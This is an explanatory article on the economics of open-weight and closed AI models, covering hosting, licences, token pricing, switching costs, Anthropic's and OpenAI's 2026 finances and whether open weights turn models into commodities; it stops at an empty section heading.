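# Open-weight and proprietary AI: business models, lock-in and the price of access

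## What is sold when an AI model is open or closed

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code or other output in response to a request. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download and run, while others keep them on machines they control and sell access. The two groups compete for many of the same customers, and people who study the industry disagree about the outcome. Customers may stay with the private services, free models may push prices down to the cost of running them, or most of the profit may go to whoever owns the chips, the data centres and the channels through which people reach AI.

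The developer of an AI model either publishes or withholds its weights, which are a file of numbers. The model turns text into more text through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. In training, the developer shows the model an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time until its predictions improve, then adjusts them further to favour useful answers. Running the finished model is called inference. Input and output are both counted in tokens, units of about a word or less.

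Anyone who has the weights and suitable machines can run inference without the developer's help, but those machines can be expensive. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is too large to run on a laptop. Its weights fill 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run. A closed model's weights stay private, so customers can reach it only through services the developer controls or licenses. As of December 2026, the main closed developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). The leading open-weight developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (GLM), all Chinese, followed by Alibaba (Qwen), MiniMax and the French company Mistral. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs a common set of tests on models,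 revised its index in October. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked highest among open-weight models.

At that point, Moonshot had been selling K3.1 Pro for four days without publishing its weights. The weights came out in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so even this open model had a single seller for nearly two weeks. Several companies also offer both open and closed models. A survey of licences by veda.ng (2026) includes open-weight models from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so it is safer to apply the terms "open" and "closed" to models than to companies.

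### The chain of sellers

Up to four kinds of business are involved in bringing an AI model to its users. The developer trains the model. A host runs it on its own machines and sells the output, usually through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. A router offers many models and hosts through one interface and one account. An application company adds instructions, memory and tools to the model through software called a harness, and sells the resulting product, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, to people who may not know or care which model it uses.

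One company can do several of these jobs. OpenAI trains the GPT models, hosts them and sells ChatGPT. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes ChatGPT as the most prominent case of a developer building an application on its own models.

The developer of a closed model decides who else may host it. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a price tracker's page, *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), showed all four charging the same price in November. Open weights remove, or at least weaken, the developer's control over hosting. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 hosts at the start of 2025 and 90 near the end of the year. Most served open-weight models, some of which were available from more than twenty hosts.

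When many hosts sell the same model, a router can choose among them for the customer. OpenRouter, the largest router, sends each request to the cheapest or fastest host and switches to another if that one fails. At the end of 2025, it charged a 5.5% fee on credit purchases. Customers who used their own account with a host instead paid OpenRouter a fee of 5% of the usual price.

### Open weights, open source and the licence

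Companies often describe open-weight models as "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in 2024, and few well-known models meet it. The definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. So that people can exercise those freedoms, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

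The developer does not have to share all its training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of medical records, which a developer may train on even if it cannot lawfully share them, provided it describes where the data came from, what they contain and how it processed them.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases in August with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. None came with the information about training data that the definition requires. (The ten points Mozilla prints beside this result are from the older definition for software, which has no rule about training data.) Some models do pass, mostly ones from research groups. Volunteers who tried out the AI definition for the Initiative passed OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the group EleutherAI,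 along with Google's older T5. They failed Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, among others.

A company that has only a model's weights can run the model, adapt it to its own work and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. But the company cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it, and to get a better version, it must wait for the developer to release one or train its own.

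Even the right to run the weights comes with conditions, which vary by licence. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets almost anyone do almost anything with it. Meta's licence for Llama 4 is not one of the two standard permissive licences, Apache and MIT, and it requires a company whose products have more than 700 million monthly users to request a second licence, which Meta may refuse. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Under its stricter licence for K3, a business that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months.

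That clause applies to the hosts best placed to undercut Moonshot. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven hosts selling K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price. A European host's listing for *Kimi K3* shows prices a third higher than Moonshot's for input and a fifth higher for output. The licence may be keeping prices up, or a model this large may cost that much to run. Either way, free weights do not guarantee that hosts will undercut one another.

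### What a model costs its seller

A developer pays for training once and for inference each time someone sends a request. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) collects estimates of training costs for models from 2023 to 2025. Computing cost about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the base model under R1, excluding earlier research and failed experiments, but later analysts doubted that figure. Llama, which was open-weight, cost about as much to train as Gemini, which was closed, because publishing the weights does not make training cheaper.

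Write F for the cost of training, Q for the number of tokens sold over the model's life, in millions, and c for the chips, electricity and staff needed to produce a million more. Then

average cost per million tokens = F/Q + c

The more tokens a developer sells, the less it has to add to c to recover F. If Meta had tried to recover $170 million from 10 trillion tokens, it would have needed to charge $17 per million tokens on top of c. Over 100 trillion tokens, roughly what OpenRouter carried for all models together in 2025, the addition falls to $1.70.

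The developer of a closed model has to recover both F and c from its customers, while a host that downloads open weights pays only c. Where enough hosts compete freely, the price falls towards c, and whoever trained the model must fund F some other way. According to Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a guide by a seller of billing software, an open model needs as much computing as a closed one of similar size, so openness removes the seller's margin but not the cost of computing.

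### How sellers charge

Hosts charge for most business API use by the token. They count input tokens (the request and any documents sent with it), output tokens (the answer), reasoning tokens (working the model writes before it answers, often unseen by the user) and cached tokens (input the host has kept from an earlier request and need not process again). Output costs more than input because a model can read a request in a single pass but has to write its answer one token at a time.

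According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a million input tokens currently cost $8, a million output tokens $40 and a million tokens read from the cache 20 cents. Suppose a request contains 2,000 tokens of new input and 18,000 cached ones, and the model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning, which is billed as output, and a 1,000-token answer. The new input costs 1.6 cents, the cached input about a third of a cent, the reasoning 16 cents and the answer 4 cents. The customer pays about 22 cents in total, nearly three quarters of it for reasoning that may never be displayed.

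Other terms raise or lower the total. Anthropic charges double for a faster mode and 10% more to guarantee that the work stays on machines in the United States. Storing text in the cache costs extra at first. Anthropic and OpenAI charge half price to customers who can wait for their results, and DeepSeek doubles its rates at peak hours.

Consumers mostly pay for subscriptions, which charge a flat monthly fee and limit usage. Moonshot's paid plans run from $19 to $199. The seller still bears the cost of every token, so it sets usage limits and adjusts them. In June 2026, Anthropic included its new model, Claude Fable 5, in subscriptions for about two weeks, with its use counting twice as much toward the limits as use of Opus. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that subscribers would then need to buy credits for the model until Anthropic had more capacity.

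Businesses can buy a subscription for each employee, called a seat. Large businesses also sign commitments to spend a minimum amount over a year or more in return for a discount. A commitment to a cloud company doesn't necessarily tie the customer to one model, because the big cloud companies sell several. But it makes anything sold elsewhere seem more expensive than its list price, because the customer owes the promised money either way.

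### Why the price of a token is not the cost of a task

In July 2026 Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, while Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. K3's list prices were therefore 30% of Fable 5's. Taboga compares these prices with the cost of running each model through the whole Artificial Analysis index, a fixed set of tests in reasoning, coding and knowledge. That cost was $2,437 for K3 and $5,631 for Fable 5, so K3 cost 43% as much to run.

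K3 generated about 130 million output tokens on the tests, compared with 63 million for the median model. At $15 per million, K3's output accounts for about $1,950 of its bill. Its rate for cached input was also 30% of Anthropic's, so if the two models had used the same number of each kind of token, K3's bill would have been about 30% of Fable's. It was 43%, which implies that K3 used roughly 1.4 times as many tokens, weighted by price. This estimate is rough because it ignores the charge for storing text in the cache, and because Anthropic's safeguards pass some Fable requests to a cheaper model.

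The cost of running a model also depends on the type of work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that K3 cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of long office tasks, even though Opus 4.8's tokens cost about two thirds more.

By November both companies had replaced these models and cut their prices, and the gap between list price and cost had turned round.

| | Open-weight | Closed | Open as a share of closed |
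|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, list price (input / output) | Kimi K3: $3 / $15 | Claude Fable 5: $10 / $50 | 30% |
| July 2026, whole test suite | $2,437 | $5,631 | 43% |
| November 2026, list price (input / output) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: $2 / $10 | Claude Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 | 25% |
| November 2026, average test task | $3.68 | $26.54 | 14% |

The November costs come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. They are weighted averages per task on a newer set of tests, while the July figures are total bills, so 43% and 14% do not measure a trend. List prices overstated the saving from the open-weight model in July and understated it in November. The two November models also differed in quality, with Fable 5.2 scoring 65 on the index and K3.1 Pro 46.

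Customers have some control over this, because many models let them choose how much effort the model uses. With Claude Fable 5.1, the version between the two in the table, output on the tests grew elevenfold from the lowest setting to the highest, while the score rose from 58 to 66. Anthropic lowered the price of cached input for this model by 75%, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the average task still cost 20% more than with Fable 5, because the new model wrote about 1.7 times as much. The amount of text in a token also varies between models. Solvimon estimates that Claude models since Opus 4.7 split the same text into about 30% more tokens than their predecessors did.

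### Loyal customers and locked-in ones

A switching cost is what a customer must spend or give up to move to another supplier, apart from the new supplier's price. With AI models, it may include rewriting instructions, repeating tests, retraining staff or losing saved conversations. Lock-in means staying with a supplier the customer would not choose if starting afresh, because switching costs more than it gains. If switching would gain a customer g dollars a month for T months and the switching cost is S dollars, the customer is locked in when g is positive but g × T is less than S.

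A company that sends Claude Fable 5.2 thirty million tokens a month and receives thirty million back would pay $1,440 a month at list price. Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost $360 for the same quantities.

The first company, a law firm, tries both models on its own contracts every few months. Its lawyers spend so much less time correcting Claude's drafts that switching to the other model would cost more than it saved. The firm would choose Claude again if it were starting afresh, and it would be just as loyal if switching were free.

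The second company makes software and has found that K3.1 Pro does its work equally well. But its engineers have spent a year fitting instructions, tests and connections to Claude, and redoing this work would cost $20,000. The savings from switching would take more than eighteen months to cover that cost, and the company expects to be choosing among different models within twelve. It therefore stays with Claude because it is locked in. Anthropic's accounts would show no difference between the two customers, which is a general problem with using usage figures as evidence of either loyalty or lock-in.

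Lock-in does the customer little further harm unless the supplier exploits it. This is called customer capture, and it can mean charging more, offering less, or taking more data or attention. Over twelve months, the software company would gain $12,960 by leaving, which is $7,040 less than the move would cost. Anthropic could therefore raise its bill by nearly $590 a month before leaving became worthwhile. Suppliers may not do this, since they also have new customers to win.

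One protection against lock-in is multi-homing, or using several competing suppliers at the same time. A company might send difficult programming to Claude and bulk translation to a DeepSeek model on a rented server, with a router directing each request. It has then already done much of the rewriting and testing that a second supplier requires, and can move work across when a price rises. An account that carries no real work protects much less, because the company would still have to do that rewriting and testing.

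## The case that customers will stay with closed services

The case depends on customers like a law firm that would choose Claude again even if switching were free. Supporters expect closed developers to keep charging far more than it costs to run a model, because the best model earns its users more than they pay for it. Lock-in might add to the profits, but the argument doesn't require it.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who wants open models to do well, argued in the newsletter Interconnects in early 2026 that the balance between open and closed models depends mainly on whether users will keep paying large margins for the top closed ones. He expects they will wherever extra ability makes them more productive. His first example is the coding agent, a model in a harness that lets it read files, run programs and fix its own mistakes, so that a programmer can hand over a whole task.

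The argument has three premises. Customers will pay for a lead in quality, the revenue from one lead pays for the next, and customers want a working service, which model weights alone do not provide.

### Why a small lead can command a high price

A model usually costs much less than the people who use it. Claude costs the law firm $1,080 a month more than Kimi K3.1 Pro would. At $200 for an hour of a lawyer's time, Claude makes up the difference if it saves the firm about five and a half hours a month in total.

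Lambert wrote that he would pay $2,000 a month for his coding tools. Claude Pro, Anthropic's basic paid plan, costs $20, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. But one enthusiast's willingness to pay doesn't show what most customers would pay, and Lambert suspects that many companies are pushing agents on staff who benefit little from them.

He compares the choice to buying a phone. Many people pay more for an iPhone than for an Android phone to avoid small annoyances, and a better tool is worth even more at work. If models become so capable that more intelligence adds little, he expects closed developers to compete on speed and efficiency instead.

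Lambert does not expect closed models to do most of the world's AI work. He thinks companies will use open models for the many jobs that only have to be done well enough, and then keep using them because the setup is expensive. He expects the business built on open models to be worth more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but with the revenue spread thinly over many firms. His claim is about who earns high margins, so a rising share of tokens for open models would not refute it.

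The best evidence on how much customers spend comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts in a prospectus before going public. It filed the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October 2026 and updated it a week later. The share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

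Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that, by the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 250 had each brought in over $10 million. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were together spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

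These customers clearly find Claude useful. But the figures don't show how many of them had tried a cheaper model on the same work, or how much more they would pay for Claude than for a model that was nearly as good. Finding out would require direct comparisons of price and use.

### How one lead pays for the next

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of sales, was therefore 85%. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, presented the figure as an answer to people who doubted that selling AI could be profitable.

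The 85% leaves out some costs of reaching customers. Anthropic counts computing for free users and fees to sales partners as sales and marketing, on which it spent $3.8 billion in the half-year. Subtracting all sales and marketing spending, including staff and advertising, would still leave about 62%. A host that charges little more than the cost of running open-weight models has no comparable surplus.

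Most of Anthropic's surplus goes back into computing. Figures from the investor data site Sacra put its compute and infrastructure costs at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 ($18.8 billion for the first nine months minus $9.9 billion for the third quarter). At most $2.4 billion of that went to serving paying customers. The other $6.5 billion or more went to research, training new models and serving free users.

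Anthropic's revenue for each dollar of this spending rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that this spending includes the cost of training new models, so in that quarter, at least, customers were covering the cost of the next model as well as the current one. The ratio fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when Anthropic rented extra computing at short notice and higher prices.

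Lambert expects this to gradually weaken the developers of open models. If they lack the revenue to cover growing research costs, they will have to stop trying to match Claude and GPT and look for niches where low prices matter more.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core plan as using its AI to speed up the development of better AI. By his account, the company warns that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Lambert thinks people exaggerate the chance that this process will give closed developers a lead that rivals can't overcome, but his own argument requires only that they keep renewing their lead.

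### A service, not a set of weights

A model's weights are of little use without a harness, tools and fast machines. Lambert argues in an earlier Interconnects essay, *What comes next with open models*, that closed developers can design these parts to work together, from the chips to the user interface. An open-weight model has to work on many hosts' machines and with many companies' tools, so nobody can tune the whole system around it.

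Moonshot and Zhipu develop open models but also sell coding subscriptions. Lambert reports very high demand for the subscriptions, even though anyone can download the weights. He thinks most people would rather pay for a cheap interface than work out how to run the model themselves.

The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes three generations of product: chatbots, assistants inside a single application, and "virtual collaborators" that accept a goal and work towards it for a long time. Such a collaborator depends on the harness and tools as well as the model. Developers also give safety reasons for withholding weights, since nobody can recall published weights or enforce limits on how people use them.

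### Where the money comes from

Anthropic earned $13.1 billion from usage fees in the first half of 2026, about 80% of its revenue. These fees cover software calling a model through an API and companies' pay-by-use access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The other $3.2 billion came from subscriptions, which include company plans as well as the individual plans, Claude Pro and Claude Max, so individuals supplied less than a fifth of revenue.

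Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft grew from about 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 48% in the first half of 2026. These cloud companies bring in customers who already have accounts and spending commitments with them, and Anthropic pays them fees in return. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that they also compete with Anthropic for users.

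Advertising can earn money from people who would never subscribe. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Anthropic has never sold advertisements and its prospectus contains no plan to, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic relies on free users to recommend Claude. Programmers who try it at home and like it persuade their employers to buy it, which has let Anthropic grow with a smaller sales force than other large suppliers of business software. The company warns investors that a rival with a stronger consumer product could win those people first.

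### Why heavy subscribers lose money for the seller

A subscriber's fee is flat, but the seller still pays for every token. If the fee is P dollars a month, a million tokens cost the seller c dollars to produce, and the subscriber uses q million of them, then

profit per subscriber = P − c × q

The seller loses money on anyone who uses more than P/c million tokens.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how widely use varies. In the third quarter, people on its Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the same plan spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500.

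Suppose a company charged ordinary and heavy users a flat $75 a month, and that serving them cost 15% of what they would have paid under usage-based pricing, in line with Anthropic's overall gross margin. An ordinary user would cost $11.25 a month to serve, leaving the company $63.75. A heavy user would cost $225, so the company would lose $150.

| Heavy users among 100 subscribers | Fees | Cost of serving them | Profit or loss |
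|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $7,500 | $2,194 | $5,306 |
| 20 | $7,500 | $5,400 | $2,100 |
| 40 | $7,500 | $9,675 | −$2,175 |

The plan breaks even when about 30 subscribers in 100 are heavy users. Gyms and mobile phone companies also rely on light users to pay for heavy ones, but a phone customer can talk for only so many hours a day, while a coding agent can work all night and one person can run several at once. A flat fee also attracts the people who expect to use the service most.

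A company that sells AI subscriptions can limit use, offer more expensive plans with higher limits, or charge heavy users by the token. It may also stop subscribers from using their plans in other companies' tools. Anthropic now earns most of its money from usage fees, which rise with the cost of serving the customer. It told investors that it had changed subscribers' limits and might do so again. It also said that some changes had led to accusations that it had been unclear about what subscribers would get.

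### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and lose

OpenAI is still private and does not publish full accounts. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, expects it to list in 2027. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, collects its recent results from figures given to investors and documents that reporters have seen.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
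|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so Anthropic's lead is smaller than the table shows. But even if all of Anthropic's sales and marketing spending in the first half had been fees to cloud partners, subtracting those fees would have reduced its revenue by only 23%. The same percentage cut to its third-quarter revenue would leave about $13 billion.

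The adjusted margins leave out some expenses, such as share-based pay and charitable contributions in Anthropic's case. With those included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed the loss on $5 billion of short-term computing, which costs much more than computing bought years ahead, and $2 billion of charges for matching donations.

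Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was far larger, at $104 billion. But $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to its financing agreements, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). As Anthropic's valuation rose, notes that investors could convert into its shares became worth more, and the company had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash.

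OpenAI's losses are more ordinary. In the third quarter it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. In 2025 it lost $21 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts the total loss, including other charges, at about $38.5 billion.

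Anthropic's results fit Lambert's argument well, because its customers pay several times what it costs to serve them, and the surplus covers most of its spending on new models. OpenAI's models also rank near the top, but the company still depends on investors to pay for much of its work, so a strong closed model can bring in a lot of revenue without making its developer profitable.

### Can a lead of months support lasting profits?

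By Lambert's own estimate, the best open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones. If a closed developer's lead lasts a year, it has that long to recover its training costs before any host can sell an equally good model at close to the cost of running it. After that, the developer has to spend more to build another lead. On this objection, the high margins of 2026 are temporary, and customers will leave once cheaper models can do their work.

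Lambert replies that customers pay for whichever model is best at the time. A phone maker can earn high margins for decades, even though rivals match each phone within a year or two, as long as it keeps releasing better ones. A programmer who upgrades whenever a better agent appears will not go back to last year's quality just because it has become cheap.

He also expects the gap to widen. Developers of open models have kept up partly through distillation, which means training their models on text that closed models produce. This worked well when a student model mostly needed the answers. Training an agent depends more on elaborate practice environments and the tasks set in them, which a closed developer can keep hidden. The next gains may come from fields such as law and health care, where much of the necessary material is not on the public web. Chinese developers also complain that they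 lack computing power.

Lambert thinks closed developers will protect their lead by offering their best models through APIs later than in their own products, or only for the most profitable uses. This would make distillation harder and save scarce computing for customers who pay more. He expects the API business to decline as a result, with the effects clear in five to ten years. Anthropic's usage fees include work done in its own coding agent, so its reliance on them does not contradict his forecast.

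Events in the third quarter of 2026 support his claim that customers pay for quality, but also show that an advantage can shrink quickly. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals', as users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Bloomberg credited OpenAI's recovery to new models, a bigger push into agents and aggressive price cuts.

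Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. That is under 4% of the quarter's revenue, so it did little damage to margins. But closed developers can push one another's prices down even if open models never catch up. Lambert expects a small group of them to share the top of the market, as a few companies do in cloud computing. They would keep their high margins only if they competed mostly on quality.

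A shortage of computing power may also be keeping prices high. Anthropic told investors that it doesn't have enough machines to meet customer demand, and Lambert expects scarce computing power and investors' subsidies to shape prices in the near term. The 85% margin may therefore reflect what customers will pay for access to any good model, as well as what they will pay extra for a leading one.

If that margin shrinks, Anthropic will still have to meet its commitments to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, some of it as late as 2045. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts the amount due by the end of September 2027 at $69.8 billion. That is slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Many of its customers, however, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June it had only about $10.8 billion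 of contracted revenue still to come.

Anthropic now offers cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they cannot cancel. These contracts would partly protect it if it lost its lead, but they would make its revenue weaker evidence for Lambert's argument, because some customers would stay only until their contracts ran out.

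## The case that open weights turn models into a commodity

An 85% gross margin means Anthropic takes in nearly $7 for every dollar it spends serving customers. Supporters of open weights doubt that any developer can sustain that margin. They expect hosts that sell access to free models to undercut one another until prices are close to the cost of computing.

Economists call a product a commodity when buyers don't care who supplies it, as with copper or wheat. According to MIT Sloan, Nagle and Yue describe the pressure that open models put on prices as "akin to commodity markets". That pressure could extend to closed models too, because few customers will pay Claude's price for work that a free model does just as well.

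### From a leaked memo to an open letter

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, made an early version of this argument in a memo to colleagues in April 2023. He wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, an advantage that keeps rivals out for long. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified Sernau as the writer.

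Someone had leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model a month before Sernau wrote, and volunteers were improving it very cheaply. A group from several universities turned LLaMA into a chatbot called Vicuna for $300. Koala, from Berkeley, cost $100 to train, and more than half the time people either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau concluded that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

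Many of the volunteers used a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are stored in large tables, and retraining a table of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns means adjusting 100 million numbers. LoRA leaves that table unchanged and trains two smaller ones, 10,000 by 5 and 5 by 10,000, whose product serves as a correction to it. The two small tables hold 100,000 numbers in total, a thousandth as many. Sernau expected people to keep adding such corrections until small models overtook giant ones.

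That part of the forecast has not held up well. The small models he admired had 13 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. His claim about what people will pay for is harder to judge because it applies only when the free model is about as good as the paid one.

Mozilla revived the argument in 2026, when open models were much stronger. In September it put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla also found that the gap reopens with each round of releases, and by November it was 19 points on a newer version of the index. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* complains as much about control as about price, and compares the supplier of a closed model to a landlord who can change the terms at any time.

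In July 2026, while Washington was debating a ban on open-weight models, a group of technology companies made a similar case in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They wrote that companies want to know they "will not become locked into a single provider". They argued that open weights help because customers can control their own data, adapt a model and run it wherever they like. About 25 companies signed at first (Park, 2026, *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn’t Show*), and 235 had signed by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

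Most of the signatories stand to gain from cheap models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them, and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out the machines. Fireworks AI and Together AI host models, while Replit and Cognition build products on models they would like to pay less for. OpenAI and Google, which earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, signed later, and Anthropic was not on the August list.

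The letter contains no figures on prices or switching, so it is better evidence of what these companies want than of the effects of open weights. But the hosts' self-interest is part of the argument, which is that prices fall because hosts can make money by undercutting whoever trained the model.

### How hosts compete to sell one model

A host starts by downloading the weights and fitting them to its machines. It then works out what its tokens cost. If a machine costs h dollars an hour, can write n million tokens in that hour and is busy for a fraction u of it, then

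cost per million tokens = h / (n × u)

A machine that costs $30 an hour and can generate 20 million tokens in that time produces them for $1.50 per million if it is always busy, and for $3 per million if it is idle half the time.

The host then lists its price on a router, next to other hosts selling the same model. A host with better software gets more tokens out of each machine, so it can undercut the others and still make a profit. A host with idle machines also has a reason to cut its price, because it pays for them whether or not they are in use. Hosts with higher costs have to leave the market or find customers who will pay extra for speed or reliability. When machines are scarce, h rises and prices go up.

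Demirer and colleagues found that the number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90 in 2025. The number of models grew from 253 to 651 over the same year. Of the 85 developers behind those models, 75 published their weights.

Competition was uneven, though. Late in the year, 14 open models each had at least ten hosts, and a few had more than 20, but 137 had only one. If one of those 137 models attracted enough customers, another host could start offering it.

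### DeepSeek's prices, before and after

The best-known case of an open model undercutting a closed one is DeepSeek's R1. In January 2025 it cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's o1-preview, the earlier of its two reasoning models, cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. According to Taboga, R1 roughly matched the full o1 on mathematics and science tests.

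DeepSeek set that price at launch, so competition among hosts did not produce it. R1 was cheap to run partly because it used only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Publishing the weights limited what DeepSeek could later charge. As Taboga points out, anyone could rent chips and sell the same model, so the cost of renting them limited the price of R1.

DeepSeek tested that limit in August 2026, when it raised the price of V4 Pro, its most capable model, from $0.87 per million output tokens to $3.96 at peak hours and half that at other times (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Announces API Price Hike* reports that analysts at KB Securities had expected the price to double at most, because other hosts would undercut anything higher. The price instead rose by a factor of 2.3 off-peak and 4.6 at peak.

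DeepSeek had this much room because it had been so much cheaper than everyone else. In June, Token Monopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers* compared what 15 hosts would charge for 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. DeepSeek's price was $91, the next lowest was $160 and the highest was $833. At the model's most common prices in November, $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens, the same usage would cost $317, near the middle of the June range.

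Open weights therefore kept DeepSeek from charging much more than other hosts, but their prices were far above its old one. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reported that demand for computing power was also outpacing supply, and that Tencent Cloud had already raised its prices twice that year and Zhipu three times. If a model is a commodity, its price should rise and fall with the cost of computing.

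### Do customers go to the cheapest host?

Seventeen hosts were selling the August version of V4 Pro by late November, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. Output prices ranged from $1.74 to $5.94 per million tokens. Seven listings were priced at $3.96, DeepSeek's own peak rate, but together they handled only 12% of the tokens.

The table shows what three kinds of listing would charge a coding agent that reads 100,000 tokens, 80,000 of them cached, and writes 1,000.

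| Output price | Input price (new / cached) | Cost of the request | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $0.10 / $0.10 | 1.5 cents | 20% (one listing) |
| $3.96 | $1.32 / $0.044 | 3.4 cents | 12% (seven listings) |
| $1.98 | $0.66 / $0.022 | 1.7 cents | 37% (three listings) |

The listing with the dearest output is the cheapest for this request, because agents read far more than they write. It was also the fastest on the page. Another listing with very cheap input and output at $4.44 took a further 18% of the tokens. Customers, or the router acting for them, seem to have found the low prices. (Some of the traffic at $1.98 may have gone to DeepSeek itself, since that is its off-peak rate.)

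Evidence from 2025 is less favourable to the commodity argument. Hosts of the same open model often charged very different prices. Demirer and colleagues also used daily price differences between hosts of one model to estimate how customers respond. When a host cut its price by 10%, its sales rose by only slightly more than 10%. The cut was hardly worth making, because the host had to produce more tokens for about the same revenue. In a true commodity market, a small cut would win a large share of the business. The estimate covers only short-run responses, and customers may respond more over a few months.

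### The same weights, but not the same service

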